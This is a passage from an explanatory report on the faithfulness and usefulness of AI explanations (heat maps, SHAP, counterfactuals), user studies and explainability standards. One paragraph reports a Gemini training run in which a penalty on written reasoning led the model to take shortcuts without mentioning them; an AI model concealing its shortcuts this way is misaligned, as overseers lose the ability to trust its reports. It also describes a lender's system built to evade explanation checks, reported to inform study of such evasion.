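| Faithfulness, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Faithfulness, ImageNette | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Instability relative to output, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Instability relative to output, ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

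The maps became more faithful by this measure and changed less when the researchers added noise to the images. But the share of wrong answers on ImageNette rose from under 4% to a third. Bhusal and colleagues say the blurring fixes the instability that adversarial training causes. It did reduce that instability, but in all six of their comparisons the blurred networks remained slightly less stable relative to their output than ordinary ones.

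They also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate the maps. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' trust in the classification rose from 2.02 with ordinary training to 3.14 with both changes, even though the networks with both changes were wrong more often.

Even so, the study supports the theory's important claim that the quality of an explanation depends on the network as well as the method. But a hospital could not apply the remedy to the network it already has, and few hospitals would give up that much accuracy. Other ways to reduce curvature might lose less.

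### When the explainer has something to lose

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone involved wants an accurate explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish this cooperative situation from cases where the parties' interests conflict, in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. A company debugging its own model wants to know what is wrong with it, but a bank that has refused a loan would prefer an explanation that the applicant cannot use against it, and the bank usually chooses how the explanation is produced.

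Whoever produces an explanation can choose from many. Bordt and colleagues used four methods to explain one person's predicted income and got markedly different answers. SHAP gave a large role to the first of the twelve features, while another method gave the largest role to the ninth. For a typical model trained on German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant. Explanations also depend on a method's settings, such as how LIME weights the altered versions of the input or how a counterfactual search measures distance.

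SHAP adds a choice that is easy to overlook, which is whom to compare the applicant with. Take again the invented lender whose score is income plus twice savings, in thousands of pounds, and the applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 2.5. For a simple sum like this, SHAP multiplies each weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average of the comparison group:

| Comparison group | Average income | Average savings | Contribution of income | Contribution of savings |
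|:---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| All customers | 45 | 5 | −15 | −5 |
| Customers of her age | 31 | 10 | −1 | −15 |

The main reason for her refusal is her income in the first row and her savings in the second, and the arithmetic is correct in both. If she suspects that the lender has undercounted her income, the lender can send her the second answer, which gives her no reason to check the income figure.

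She could not show that the other answer was the right one, because there is no independent standard to check it against. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision. Tests like Adebayo's can rule out absurd methods, but they cannot show which of the reasonable ones is right. Several different answers may therefore satisfy the GDPR's requirement to explain the principles "actually applied", which gives a controller more room than the requirement seems to allow.

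Some explanations can still be checked. Anyone who can submit a test application can find out whether "You would have got the loan with an income of £45,000" is true. The applicant normally cannot submit one. An examiner with that access could, but Bordt and colleagues think such an examiner should ignore the bank's explanations and test the system directly for discrimination. This is consistent with the case for testing and appeal, but it helps an individual only if some authority takes up her complaint.

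LIME and SHAP mostly feed a model artificial inputs, and a dishonest lender could build a system that recognises them. The system would decide real applications by race but switch to a harmless rule whenever the data looked artificial, so the explanation would describe the harmless rule. Rawal and colleagues propose a check called AXE that uses only real cases. It takes the features that the explanation ranks highest, finds the people most similar to the applicant in those features alone, and tests whether the model's predictions for them match its prediction for her. If the system decides by race and the explanation names an irrelevant feature, people who are alike in that feature will get different results.

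AXE detected this manipulation every time in their tests. But if postcode closely tracks race, both will predict the decisions about equally well, and AXE will have difficulty identifying which one the system used. AXE is also designed for tabular data, where "similar in these three features" has a clear meaning that it lacks for pixels.

The courier and the platform are in this kind of conflict because the platform may owe him lost earnings. Bordt and colleagues consider medical diagnosis somewhat cooperative. That seems right during the patient's treatment, but much less so once she sues.

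### Equally good networks, different reasons

The choice of network can change the explanation even when nobody intends it to. Bordt and colleagues trained two different models on diabetes data. The models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could give quite different explanations for the same prediction depending on the model.

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, found something similar for images. They added a small network to each of six pretrained image networks, including a relative of DenseNet-121, to predict how authentic people would find 1,367 AI-generated pictures. They trained ten versions of each and compared the heat maps from Grad-CAM, LIME and a masking method. Several networks predicted the ratings well, reaching about 80% of what the noise in the human ratings allowed.

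Versions of the same network mostly produced similar maps, which is not very surprising because only the small added part differed between them. Maps from different networks generally agreed only weakly, even when the networks predicted the ratings about equally well. Two of the networks had succeeded mainly by tracking picture quality, which correlates with authenticity.

These maps may all have been faithful. If two networks use different parts of a picture, correct explanations of them should differ, and Rawal and colleagues also want an explanation to reveal such differences. But the finding limits what a recipient can infer from a map. If the hospital had bought another equally accurate network, the patient could have received the same flag with a different patch highlighted. Her heat map describes at best one piece of software, and she would be wrong to treat it as a description of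 the disease.

### Networks that explain themselves in words

Some newer systems, called *vision-language models*, combine a language model with a component that processes images. They can answer questions about an X-ray and write out their reasons. A sentence about a shadow in the left lung can report what the system detected only if the X-ray influenced the answer, however fluent the sentence is.

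Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested this without relying on the systems' own words. They asked whether a finding was present, then repeated the question with another patient's X-ray. Sometimes the new patient also had the finding (or also lacked it), and sometimes the correct answer was the opposite. They also covered the area that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that changed:

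| System | New X-ray, same correct answer | New X-ray, opposite correct answer | Marked area covered |
|:---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 17.5% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 33.5% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | too few answers |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered yes to every question. Mistral's answers changed about as often when they should have stayed the same as when they should have changed. The other three models clearly used the image, but when the correct answer reversed, they left unchanged about half of the answers they had originally gotten right. Ordinary accuracy scores can hide these failures. A language model that never received an X-ray scored 91.8% on a set of questions where the finding was always present, because it nearly always said yes.

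The last column needs more care because a disease often leaves signs outside the marked rectangle. When two radiologists took the same test on 100 X-rays, covering the marked area changed 38.4% of one's correct answers and 13.3% of the other's. So if covering the area doesn't change a system's answer, that is weak evidence that the system ignored the finding. Giving every patient the same answer is very strong evidence that it did.

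Lotfinia and colleagues tested yes-or-no answers rather than written reasons, and only models with openly available weights. Their results set a minimum condition. If swapping in another patient's X-ray does not change the answer, no description of the X-ray can be the reason for it. A system can meet this condition and use the image, yet still describe its reasons wrongly. Lotfinia and colleagues cite an earlier study of medical image questions in which OpenAI's GPT-4V gave flawed reasoning for more than a third of its correct answers, most often about the image itself.

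Training can also directly shape what a model writes about itself, a weakness of written reasons that heat maps do not share. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model mentioned fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had taught the model to leave shortcuts out of its account, which Google gives as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

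A provider of medical software could easily create the same pressure in an X-ray system as in Gemini. If it trained the system to write explanations that patients rate highly or that lawyers find unobjectionable, the system could learn to mention the shadow in the lung and omit the metal letter in the corner of the X-ray, so its explanations would look better while becoming less faithful.

### What would settle the question

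Researchers could test explanation methods most directly by building networks that rely on a known feature. They could add a small mark to most of the training X-rays that show a lesion, then confirm that the network has learned to use the mark by adding it to healthy X-rays, removing it from others, and seeing whether the predictions change. Then they could check which methods reveal the mark. They would also need networks that ignore the mark, to check that a method doesn't highlight it regardless of whether the network uses it.

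Adebayo and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). The methods they tested did badly when the user did not know what to look for, especially with signals such as a blurred background, which has no single location for a heat map to mark. Some methods also suggested that a network relied on a planted signal when it did not. This is the best direct evidence against using heat maps to discover unknown faults. Newer concept methods and written explanations should be tested in the same way, at several hospitals and against the network's plain confidence, which Chapagai and colleagues found hard to beat. The researchers should also choose the method and its settings in advance, or they will be as free as the bank to choose them afterwards.

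A theorist would have to extend the work of Günther and colleagues to images and replace certainty with probability. The useful result would be an estimate of how many networks that engineers might realistically train are compatible with a given heat map, and how differently those networks behave.

An expert who is given access to the network can test the explanation in an individual case without waiting for any of this. If the patient's heat map is brightest over the metal letter and the letter did cause the flag, covering the letter should lower the score, and covering an equally large patch elsewhere should lower it much less. The comparison is needed because any black rectangle makes an X-ray look unusual. If both patches have the same effect, the patient has no good reason to believe that the letter caused the flag. If only covering the letter lowers the score much, she has evidence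 about what the network did that doesn't depend on trusting the map.

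## Whether people can use the explanations they are given

Even if an expert confirms that the network flagged the patient because of the metal letter, this explanation is useful to the patient only if she understands it and can act on it. Supporters of heat maps, counterfactuals and readable networks mostly expect that people can do both, while those who prefer testing and appeal have doubts.

Studies often fail to separate four possible effects of an explanation. It might make a person feel informed, let her predict what the network will do with another image, help her notice a wrong result, or help her get a wrong decision changed. Any of these can happen without the others. The courier knows that the face in his selfie is his own, so he needs no help to notice the mistake, but he may still be unable to get back into the app.

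### Liking explanations without using them

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), 16 hospital staff, mostly ward managers, tried a program that suggests changes to a shift plan. Each saw six suggestions with a short explanation, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without. The researchers coded 49 remarks about explanations, of which 32 were positive and four negative. But participants accepted an average of 4.50 of the six suggestions with explanations and 4.44 of the six without, and they were about equally confident either way.

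Eye-tracking glasses showed that participants spent 24% of their viewing time on the suggestions when explanations were on the screen, up from 19% without them, and 65% on the shift plan, down from 73%. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that the explanations reassured people, who relied on them instead of checking. The study cannot show whether decisions got worse, because it had so few participants and no correct answers to compare with. The explanations also gave participants little help in judging the suggestions, because nobody can tell whether a change reduces overstaffing without looking at the plan.

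*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports a similar gap between opinion and behaviour in a larger experiment. In it, 86 intensive-care doctors each chose doses of two drugs for 16 patients. An AI system's recommendations changed what they prescribed, but adding an explanation did not increase that influence. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were had no relation to whether the explanations affected their doses.

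People nevertheless seem willing to give up accuracy for explanations. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked online workers how much more accurate a network without explanations would have to be before they chose it over one with explanations. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses, such as naming birds, and 10.9 for high-risk ones, such as driving. London would think it a mistake to give up that much accuracy, especially since the same workers got little from the explanations.

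Ratings are still a common way to evaluate new methods. Kůr and colleagues asked volunteers to judge LLEXICORP's texts, and Bhusal and colleagues asked students to rate heat maps. Both groups reported only their impressions, which can change with use. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* reports that after clinicians worked with an AI system for estimating the age of a foetus, their average rating of how comfortable they were with using such systems in practice fell from 4.30 to 3.50 out of 5.

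### Predicting what the system will do

A harder test is whether people can predict the system's answers. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this test to find out how faithful an explanation has to be. Its 200 participants saw computer-generated line charts that a simulated AI sorted into class A or class B. Highlighting on each chart was supposed to mark the stretch that decided the class. It matched that stretch exactly for one group and overlapped with it by 85%, 70% or 55% for the others. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 more charts.

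Participants did worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Faithfulness therefore matters to users, though a small gain on a faithfulness measure may make no difference to them. Faithfulness is also not enough, since even with perfect highlighting only some participants did much better than guessing. A few predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

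Participants' ratings of the explanations matched their success only when the highlighting was fully correct. Baer and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, but it is worrying for the patient, because she cannot rely on her own sense of having understood a heat map to tell her if it is unfaithful.

Counterfactuals describe a concrete change, which might make them easier to use. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested them on 236 online workers who estimated Dutch house prices with an AI model's help. One group saw only the model's prediction. A second also saw SHAP values, and a third saw a counterfactual with exact values, describing a house that the model would price €50,000 lower. The fourth group's counterfactual gave ranges, much like the limits on the loan card. For example, it might give a living area between 105 and 115 square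 metres instead of exactly 110 (the numbers are invented).

When participants could see the model's prediction and any explanation, only the group given ranges estimated the true prices significantly better than the group given no explanation. Participants then had to guess the model's prediction before seeing it, and none of the explanations helped. Finally, they chose for each house whether to rely on themselves or the model. The group given ranges chose the model more often than the group given no explanation, but not when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about the house.

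The differences between the three kinds of explanation were not statistically significant, so Röber and colleagues go too far in saying that the results clearly show the superiority of ranges. Better price estimates are also weak evidence of understanding. The model was generally more accurate than the participants, so anyone who moved closer to its prediction would have improved without knowing how it worked. The group with ranges relied on the model more, which fits that interpretation. Guessing the model's prediction was a more direct test of understanding, and ranges made no detectable difference on that task.

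People can struggle to use an explanation even when it is exact and the rule for reading it is simple. Kim and colleagues tested BagNet, a network that makes a heat map for each class and picks the class whose map has the highest total. Participants saw four of these maps for a photograph of a bird and had to say which class the network had picked, so they only needed to find the reddest map. They succeeded 50% of the time when the network was right about the bird and 30% when it was wrong, compared with 25% for guessing, probably because the maps looked too similar.

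### Reading too much into an explanation

Some mistakes come from using an explanation to answer a question it does not cover. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a fictional applicant for a higher credit limit. The participants looked at SHAP values, a counterfactual, and curves showing how the score would change if one feature changed. They mostly understood what each explanation showed, but when an explanation didn't cover a question, they rarely said they couldn't tell and instead worked out an answer from their own assumptions.

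One participant saw that three features had lowered the score and concluded that "we need to increase them". This does not follow from SHAP values, and Günther and colleagues meant their card for doctors to prevent the same mistake. Seven of the nine participants thought the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones for the original decision, but which features appear there depends partly on how the search measures distance.

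Giving people more explanations did not reliably correct their misreadings. When participants saw all three explanations together, many relied on their favourite and treated the others as confirmation. Many misreadings also remained after a chatbot answered participants' questions with a more suitable explanation, because it never told them why the original explanation could not answer the question.

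Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that did. They tested it on 316 online participants, each of whom saw either SHAP values or curves. Some participants first practised with the chatbot, but nobody could use it during the test. Six of the ten test questions had no answer in the explanation, and the table gives the share of these that participants recognised as unanswerable:

| | SHAP values | Curves |
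|:---|:---:|:---:|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that stated the explanation's limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that stated the limits and supplied a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Participants who had used the full chatbot also did better on the answerable questions, so they had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" every time. For SHAP values, their accuracy on these questions rose from 68% to 80%. But they still missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions, and they took the test soon after the practice.

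People who had seen only the explanation found it about as easy to understand as the others did. So a deployer that asks recipients whether its explanations are clear will not discover that recipients are misreading them. It would learn more if it also asked a few questions that recipients cannot answer from the explanation, as Xuan and colleagues recommend.

### Noticing that the system is wrong

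In 19 experiments with 950 online workers, Kim and colleagues tested whether explanations help people to recognise wrong answers. Some participants saw one answer with its explanation and said whether they thought the answer was correct. Others saw explanations for four possible answers and picked the one they thought correct. The researchers hid the names of the classes so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. For photographs of birds, the results were:

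| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|:---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Believed the network when it was right | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Believed the network when it was wrong | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Picked the correct answer when the network was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Picked the correct answer when the network was wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | not tested | not tested |

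Participants believed more than half of the wrong answers with every method. Grad-CAM helped them most in picking the correct answer when the network was right, but they did little better than guessing when the network was wrong.

ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, is a useful test of Rudin's position because people can follow its steps. Participants judged a simple example of a decision tree correctly 86.5% of the time, so they understood how trees work. But each step in ProtoTree depends on how closely a patch of the photograph resembles a stored patch. Participants' own ratings of this resemblance barely correlated with the network's (0.06), which makes the tree hard for them to check.

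Expertise does not solve the problem. In a randomised study, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians in the United States to judge what had caused acute respiratory failure in a series of patients. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when heat maps were shown as explanations. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heat maps. That difference of about two points could be due to chance. The data are compatible with heat maps giving a benefit of up to 7.2 points, but even that would be smaller than the 11.3-point loss.

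The heat maps gave the clinicians a hint by clearly marking irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

Later studies have mostly had similar results. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. An AI prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, but this further improvement was not statistically significant. Chapagai and colleagues had found that the maps for wrong flags usually look as plausible as those for correct ones, so doctors may see little sign of an error.

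Another reason is that people often don't read explanations closely, as Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*. Their 283 participants predicted which university students would drop out, saw the AI's suggestion and then chose again. In one task, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants who received it missed it. This was the easiest task, and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to read on.

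The form of the explanation mattered more when the AI's answer differed from the participant's own. Participants with no experience of AI who received written explanations switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so the text persuaded them without helping them tell good advice from bad. Those with experience of AI switched 51.1% of the time when it was right and 36.9% when it was wrong. If a bank has a language model write its refusal letters, most of the people who receive them will have no experience of AI.

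Some results are more hopeful. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) compared two ways of choosing training examples to show beside a prediction. Examples chosen for their important features made non-experts slightly better at noticing errors. With these examples, they rated wrong classifications as less correct than they did with ordinary nearest neighbours (2.49 compared with 2.83), while their ratings of correct classifications hardly changed.

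*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* provides weaker evidence than its title suggests. All the advice in the study was correct, so a participant who believed any advice that came with an explanation would have done very well.

### Who took part, and whether anyone contested a decision

None of these experiments measured whether an explanation helped someone overturn a decision about themselves. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) discusses how far counterfactuals can help people contest decisions, but by argument rather than experiment. One objection it reports is that people need statistical and specialist knowledge to interpret explanations correctly, and most don't have it. The interviews by Xuan and colleagues support this objection.

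Studies usually test explanations on the people who would operate a system, or on online workers playing that role. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 online participants made parole decisions using explanations that the researchers had simulated with random numbers. Studies that consider the people affected by a decision often use fictional ones. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), laypeople with no loan of their own at stake judged explanations in written scenarios, including one about a woman called Jane whose bank had refused her a loan.

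The best count of who takes part in tests of AI explanations comes from health care. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 studies that tested explanations from working AI systems on people. In 75 of them, the participants mainly had medical training. Only three tested how people who had experienced a particular health condition used the explanations. The review lists none of these three among the 27 studies that used images or the 37 that used neural networks, so it includes no test of how patients interpret a heat map of their own X-ray.

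Such studies may be a little less rare than the review suggests, because it covers only work published by May 2024 and excludes studies whose participants had no relevant knowledge of the task. But patients did qualify, and very few studies had recruited them. One reason is probably that online workers are easier to study. A Grad-CAM experiment with 50 of them cost Kim and colleagues $70, while researchers studying patients have to find them through a hospital and protect their records.

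There is slightly more evidence about what people in this position want to know. The job seekers and retirees whom Schmude and colleagues interviewed asked about the system's data and technical details, but also about its context and how people would use it. Xuan and colleagues judged that 77.5% of the questions from the online participants who practised with the chatbots could not be answered from the explanation they had. Among participants who had SHAP values, the most common such question was how the applicant could get a better score.

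The nurse-scheduling study also included four nurses who work the shifts such a program helps to plan. The staff as a whole wanted the program to consider colleagues' wishes and wanted a human to review the plan. One participant worried that managers could use an optimised plan to justify cutting jobs. Explaining the program's suggestions would not address any of these concerns, because they are about how the hospital uses the program.

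### Bad explanations or bad tests

One interpretation of this evidence is that explanations of this kind do not work. Heat maps, prototypes and text have failed to help online workers and doctors catch errors, and they sometimes make people trust the network more when they should trust it less. On this view, the hospital should spend its money on testing the network and giving patients a second reading.

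Others blame the design of the explanations. Three of the 16 participants in the nurse-scheduling study never noticed the explanations. Xuan and colleagues greatly improved people's answers by telling them what an explanation could not show, without changing the explanation. The review of medical imaging describes an experiment with 118 non-experts in which counterfactual images scored higher than two kinds of heat map on understanding, trust and satisfaction.

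The tests also have faults. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that Kim and colleagues asked participants for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities. They also hid the scores that prototype networks add up, so participants did not see the explanation as the network uses it. An online worker with no stake in the answer may also read less carefully than a courier who has lost a day's pay.

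There is a strong case that poor design causes people to misread explanations, but a much weaker case that it causes them to miss the model's errors. If a heat map looks the same for a false alarm as for a real lesion, a better caption will not help the patient tell them apart. Poor measurement can make explanations look worse than they are, but it can also make them look better, as it does in studies that collect ratings or show only correct advice.

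A trial with people who have just received a decision could separate the two readings. A delivery platform could run one with couriers who fail its selfie check. A member of staff would compare the photographs in every case within an hour, so that nobody lost much work and the researchers learned which lockouts were mistakes. Until then, each courier would have one of four messages, chosen at random:

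- a notice of the lockout with a link to appeal
- the notice and a polite sentence that explains nothing
- the notice and a heat map
- the notice and a cause in words, such as the helmet strap, with the change that should fix it and the conditions under which that advice holds

The researchers would first have to confirm that the heat maps and the stated causes were faithful by altering the selfies. Otherwise, a poor result could mean that the explanations were false or that couriers could not use true ones.

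The main outcome would be the share of wrongly locked-out couriers who got back in within the hour, through a new selfie or an appeal. The researchers would separately ask the couriers how well informed they felt and have them predict whether other selfies would pass. If 20% got back in with the bare notice, the trial would need about 290 wrongly locked-out couriers per message to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%.

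Couriers already know their own faces, so researchers would need a second trial, with patients, to test whether explanations help people notice errors. Radiologists would read every X-ray as usual, and the researchers would record whether patients with false alarms asked for a second reading more often than patients with real lesions.

If explanations in general don't help, couriers who learn the cause will get back in no more often than those who get the bare notice. If the fault is in the usual designs, couriers who learn the cause will get back in more often, but those who see the heat map will not. The polite sentence tests whether any message containing a sentence that sounds like a reason encourages people to try again.

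## What technical standards ask for, and what a testable one could require

No law requires a platform or hospital to run such a trial before it sends people explanations, but a *technical standard* could. A technical standard is a document in which companies, engineers and public bodies agree on how to build, describe or test something. Most standards are voluntary, although laws and purchase contracts often refer to them.

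A standard can contain requirements, usually worded with "shall", and guidance, usually worded with "should". "Explanations should be easy for patients to understand" is guidance, and a hospital can hardly fail it. A requirement is testable if two examiners working separately would normally reach the same verdict. For example, a hospital could fail the requirement that "at least 70 of 100 patients shall correctly state what the heat map marks", because an examiner can recruit the patients and count the correct answers.

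### Four principles from NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published principles for AI systems that are meant to explain themselves. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, define them as follows:

- *Explanation*: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its output or its process.
- *Meaningful*: the intended recipients can understand the explanation.
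- *Explanation accuracy*: the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output.
- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough.

Phillips and colleagues attach no measure of quality to the explanation principle, so a wrong and unreadable heat map would satisfy it. They distinguish explanation accuracy, which is close to faithfulness, from the accuracy of the decision. They report that researchers were still developing ways to measure both explanation accuracy and meaningfulness.

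Knowledge limits are the easiest of the four to test. Phillips and colleagues imagine a bird classifier that receives a picture of an apple and reports that it can find no bird. If the picture shows a bird but is too blurry, the classifier reports that instead of naming a species. An examiner could send an X-ray network a picture of a hand and see whether the network rejects it. DenseNet-121 would fail this test because it computes 14 scores for any image of the right size, so its maker would have to add a check. It is much harder to build a check that flags an ordinary chest X-ray from a hospital where the thresholds no longer work.

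### Graded levels from IEEE

The engineering association IEEE took a more concrete approach in its standard IEEE 7001-2021. Alan Winfield and colleagues described the draft in *IEEE P7001* (2021). It grades transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five audiences: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal proceedings. These are the levels for users:

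| Level | What the user gets |
|:---:|:---|
| 1 | Information on how the system works and how it will behave in typical situations |
| 2 | Interactive training material |
| 3 | A brief, immediate answer to "Why did you just do that?" |
| 4 | An answer to "What would you do if…?" |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user |

The courier takes his own selfie, so he could count as a user. At level 3 the app would show him why it had locked him out, and at level 4 he could ask whether a photograph without the helmet would pass. The patient probably does not count as a user, because the radiologist operates the software. She fits better among the general public, whose levels mainly concern knowing that an AI system is present and what data it collects.

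The standard is testable because an assessor can check whether the function required at each level exists, but this check doesn't measure how good the function's answers are. IEEE's definition of transparency requires honest information, yet the levels set no limit on how often an answer may be wrong. The designer or buyer also chooses which level to aim for.

### A catalogue from ISO and IEC

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published the technical specification TS 6254 in September 2025. Its introduction describes it as practical guidance, with a non-exhaustive list of approaches that organisations can use to comply with regulation (ISO/IEC, 2025). It covers methods applied after training as well as models that are readable by design. It has sections on affected people, whom it calls AI subjects, and on evaluating explanations, and an annex on the limitations of explanations.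 The maker of an X-ray network can use it to choose a suitable method for patients, but it sets no requirements that the maker could fail to meet. A copy costs 204 Swiss francs on the ISO/IEC website, which will put off most patients who want to know what it recommends.

Some terms in the draft that ISO/IEC circulated in March 2025 could support a test. *Behavioural accuracy* is how closely the outcomes an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions. *Simulatability* is people's ability to work out the output in their heads from the information they receive. Researchers could measure both by counting. For example, they could give people the explanations for 100 X-rays without the results, ask which ones the network flagged, and report the share of correct answers.

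The same draft defines "explanation" too loosely for an affected person. It distinguishes a *rationale*, which identifies causes that affected the decision, from a *justification*, which would be sufficient to reach the decision, whether or not it played any part in it. Either one counts as an explanation if it is put into understandable words. A bank's letter giving an applicant's income as the reason for a refusal would count even if her address had decided it, whereas NIST's accuracy principle would rule that letter out.

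NIST, IEEE and ISO agree that an explanation has to suit its audience, and NIST and IEEE also want it to accurately reflect the system. But a provider could follow all three documents without learning how often its explanations are wrong or how many patients understand them.

### Where the European standards stand

European standards matter more because they have legal effect. If a high-risk system follows a *harmonised standard*, the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing these standards for the AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the topics the Commission has requested, including transparency, human oversight and accuracy.

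The first standard to appear was EN 18286, on quality management, which CEN-CENELEC announced in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. It sets requirements for how a provider organises its work, so the patient would learn nothing from the provider's compliance about why the network flagged her.

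The transparency standard, prEN 18229-2, is not finished. *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German electrical engineering association VDE, still called it a draft on 3 November. A companion draft on human oversight was open for public comment until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

Even a finished harmonised standard would not settle what a deployer owes an affected person under Article 86 of the AI Act, so a deployer could not answer a complaint under that article by pointing to one. Article 40 creates the presumption of conformity, which the European Commission's request to the standards bodies describes as covering Articles 9 to 15. Those articles set requirements for the system itself. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Omnibus, added a paragraph to Article 40 about standards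 for products that fall under several laws, but the only parts of the AI Act it mentions are Sections 2 and 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

The transparency standard could still help affected people indirectly, because deployers can pass on what providers tell them. If the standard required providers to report error rates for different kinds of X-ray machine, a hospital could tell a patient the rate for the kind used on her. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as intended mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so any benefit to affected people would depend on what deployers did with the information.

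### Seventeen properties and three legal tasks

Researchers have tried to fill the gap by working out which kinds of explanation would satisfy which laws. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) listed 17 properties that an explanation or the process around it can have. They took 12 from an earlier review and added five, including a way for people to object to a decision. They then judged which properties are needed for three legal tasks: checking advice before a company director relies on it, giving people a right to an explanation, and showing that a product is free of defects.

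For the right to an explanation, they require among other things that the explanation be correct, that the same input always produce the same explanation, and that it show why the system produced this outcome rather than another. They also require separate statements of confidence for the prediction and the explanation. They conclude that current methods fall short, above all on correctness and confidence. An X-ray network's score gives at least a rough idea of its confidence in the flag, but an ordinary heat map comes with no estimate of how likely it is to be right.

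Fresz and colleagues suggest using several explanation methods and checking whether they agree, as a substitute for guaranteed correctness. They admit that agreement is not proof and that there is no established way to resolve disagreement. On X-rays, this would often leave the hospital with a disagreement it could not settle, since LIME agreed only weakly with Grad-CAM and SHAP when Chapagai and colleagues compared them.

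Fresz and colleagues also doubted that a counterfactual alone was enough, because it reveals little about how the system reached its decision. They recommended adding which features mattered. The EU's judges have since suggested that something close to a counterfactual could suffice for profiling like CK's, so the legal minimum may be lower than Fresz and colleagues expected.

### Scoring methods against the AI Act

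Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rated each of ten explanation methods, all of which work with any kind of model, from 1 to 5 on seven properties. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, and the researchers reviewed these against the published literature and changed every one. The ratings are relative, so a 5 for SHAP mainly means it did better than the other nine.

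A legal expert on the team decided how strongly each provision of the Act calls for each property. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. For each of three categories (faithfulness, robustness and complexity), the score is a weighted average:

category score = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ (5 × sum of weights)

The overall score is the average of the three categories. The table shows the scores for SHAP, LIME, Anchors and DiCE under Article 86. Anchors looks for a short if-then rule that nearly always leads to the same prediction, and DiCE searches for several different counterfactuals.

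| Property | Weight | SHAP | Anchors | DiCE | LIME |
|:---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Includes only what mattered | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Omits nothing that mattered | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Stable under small changes | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
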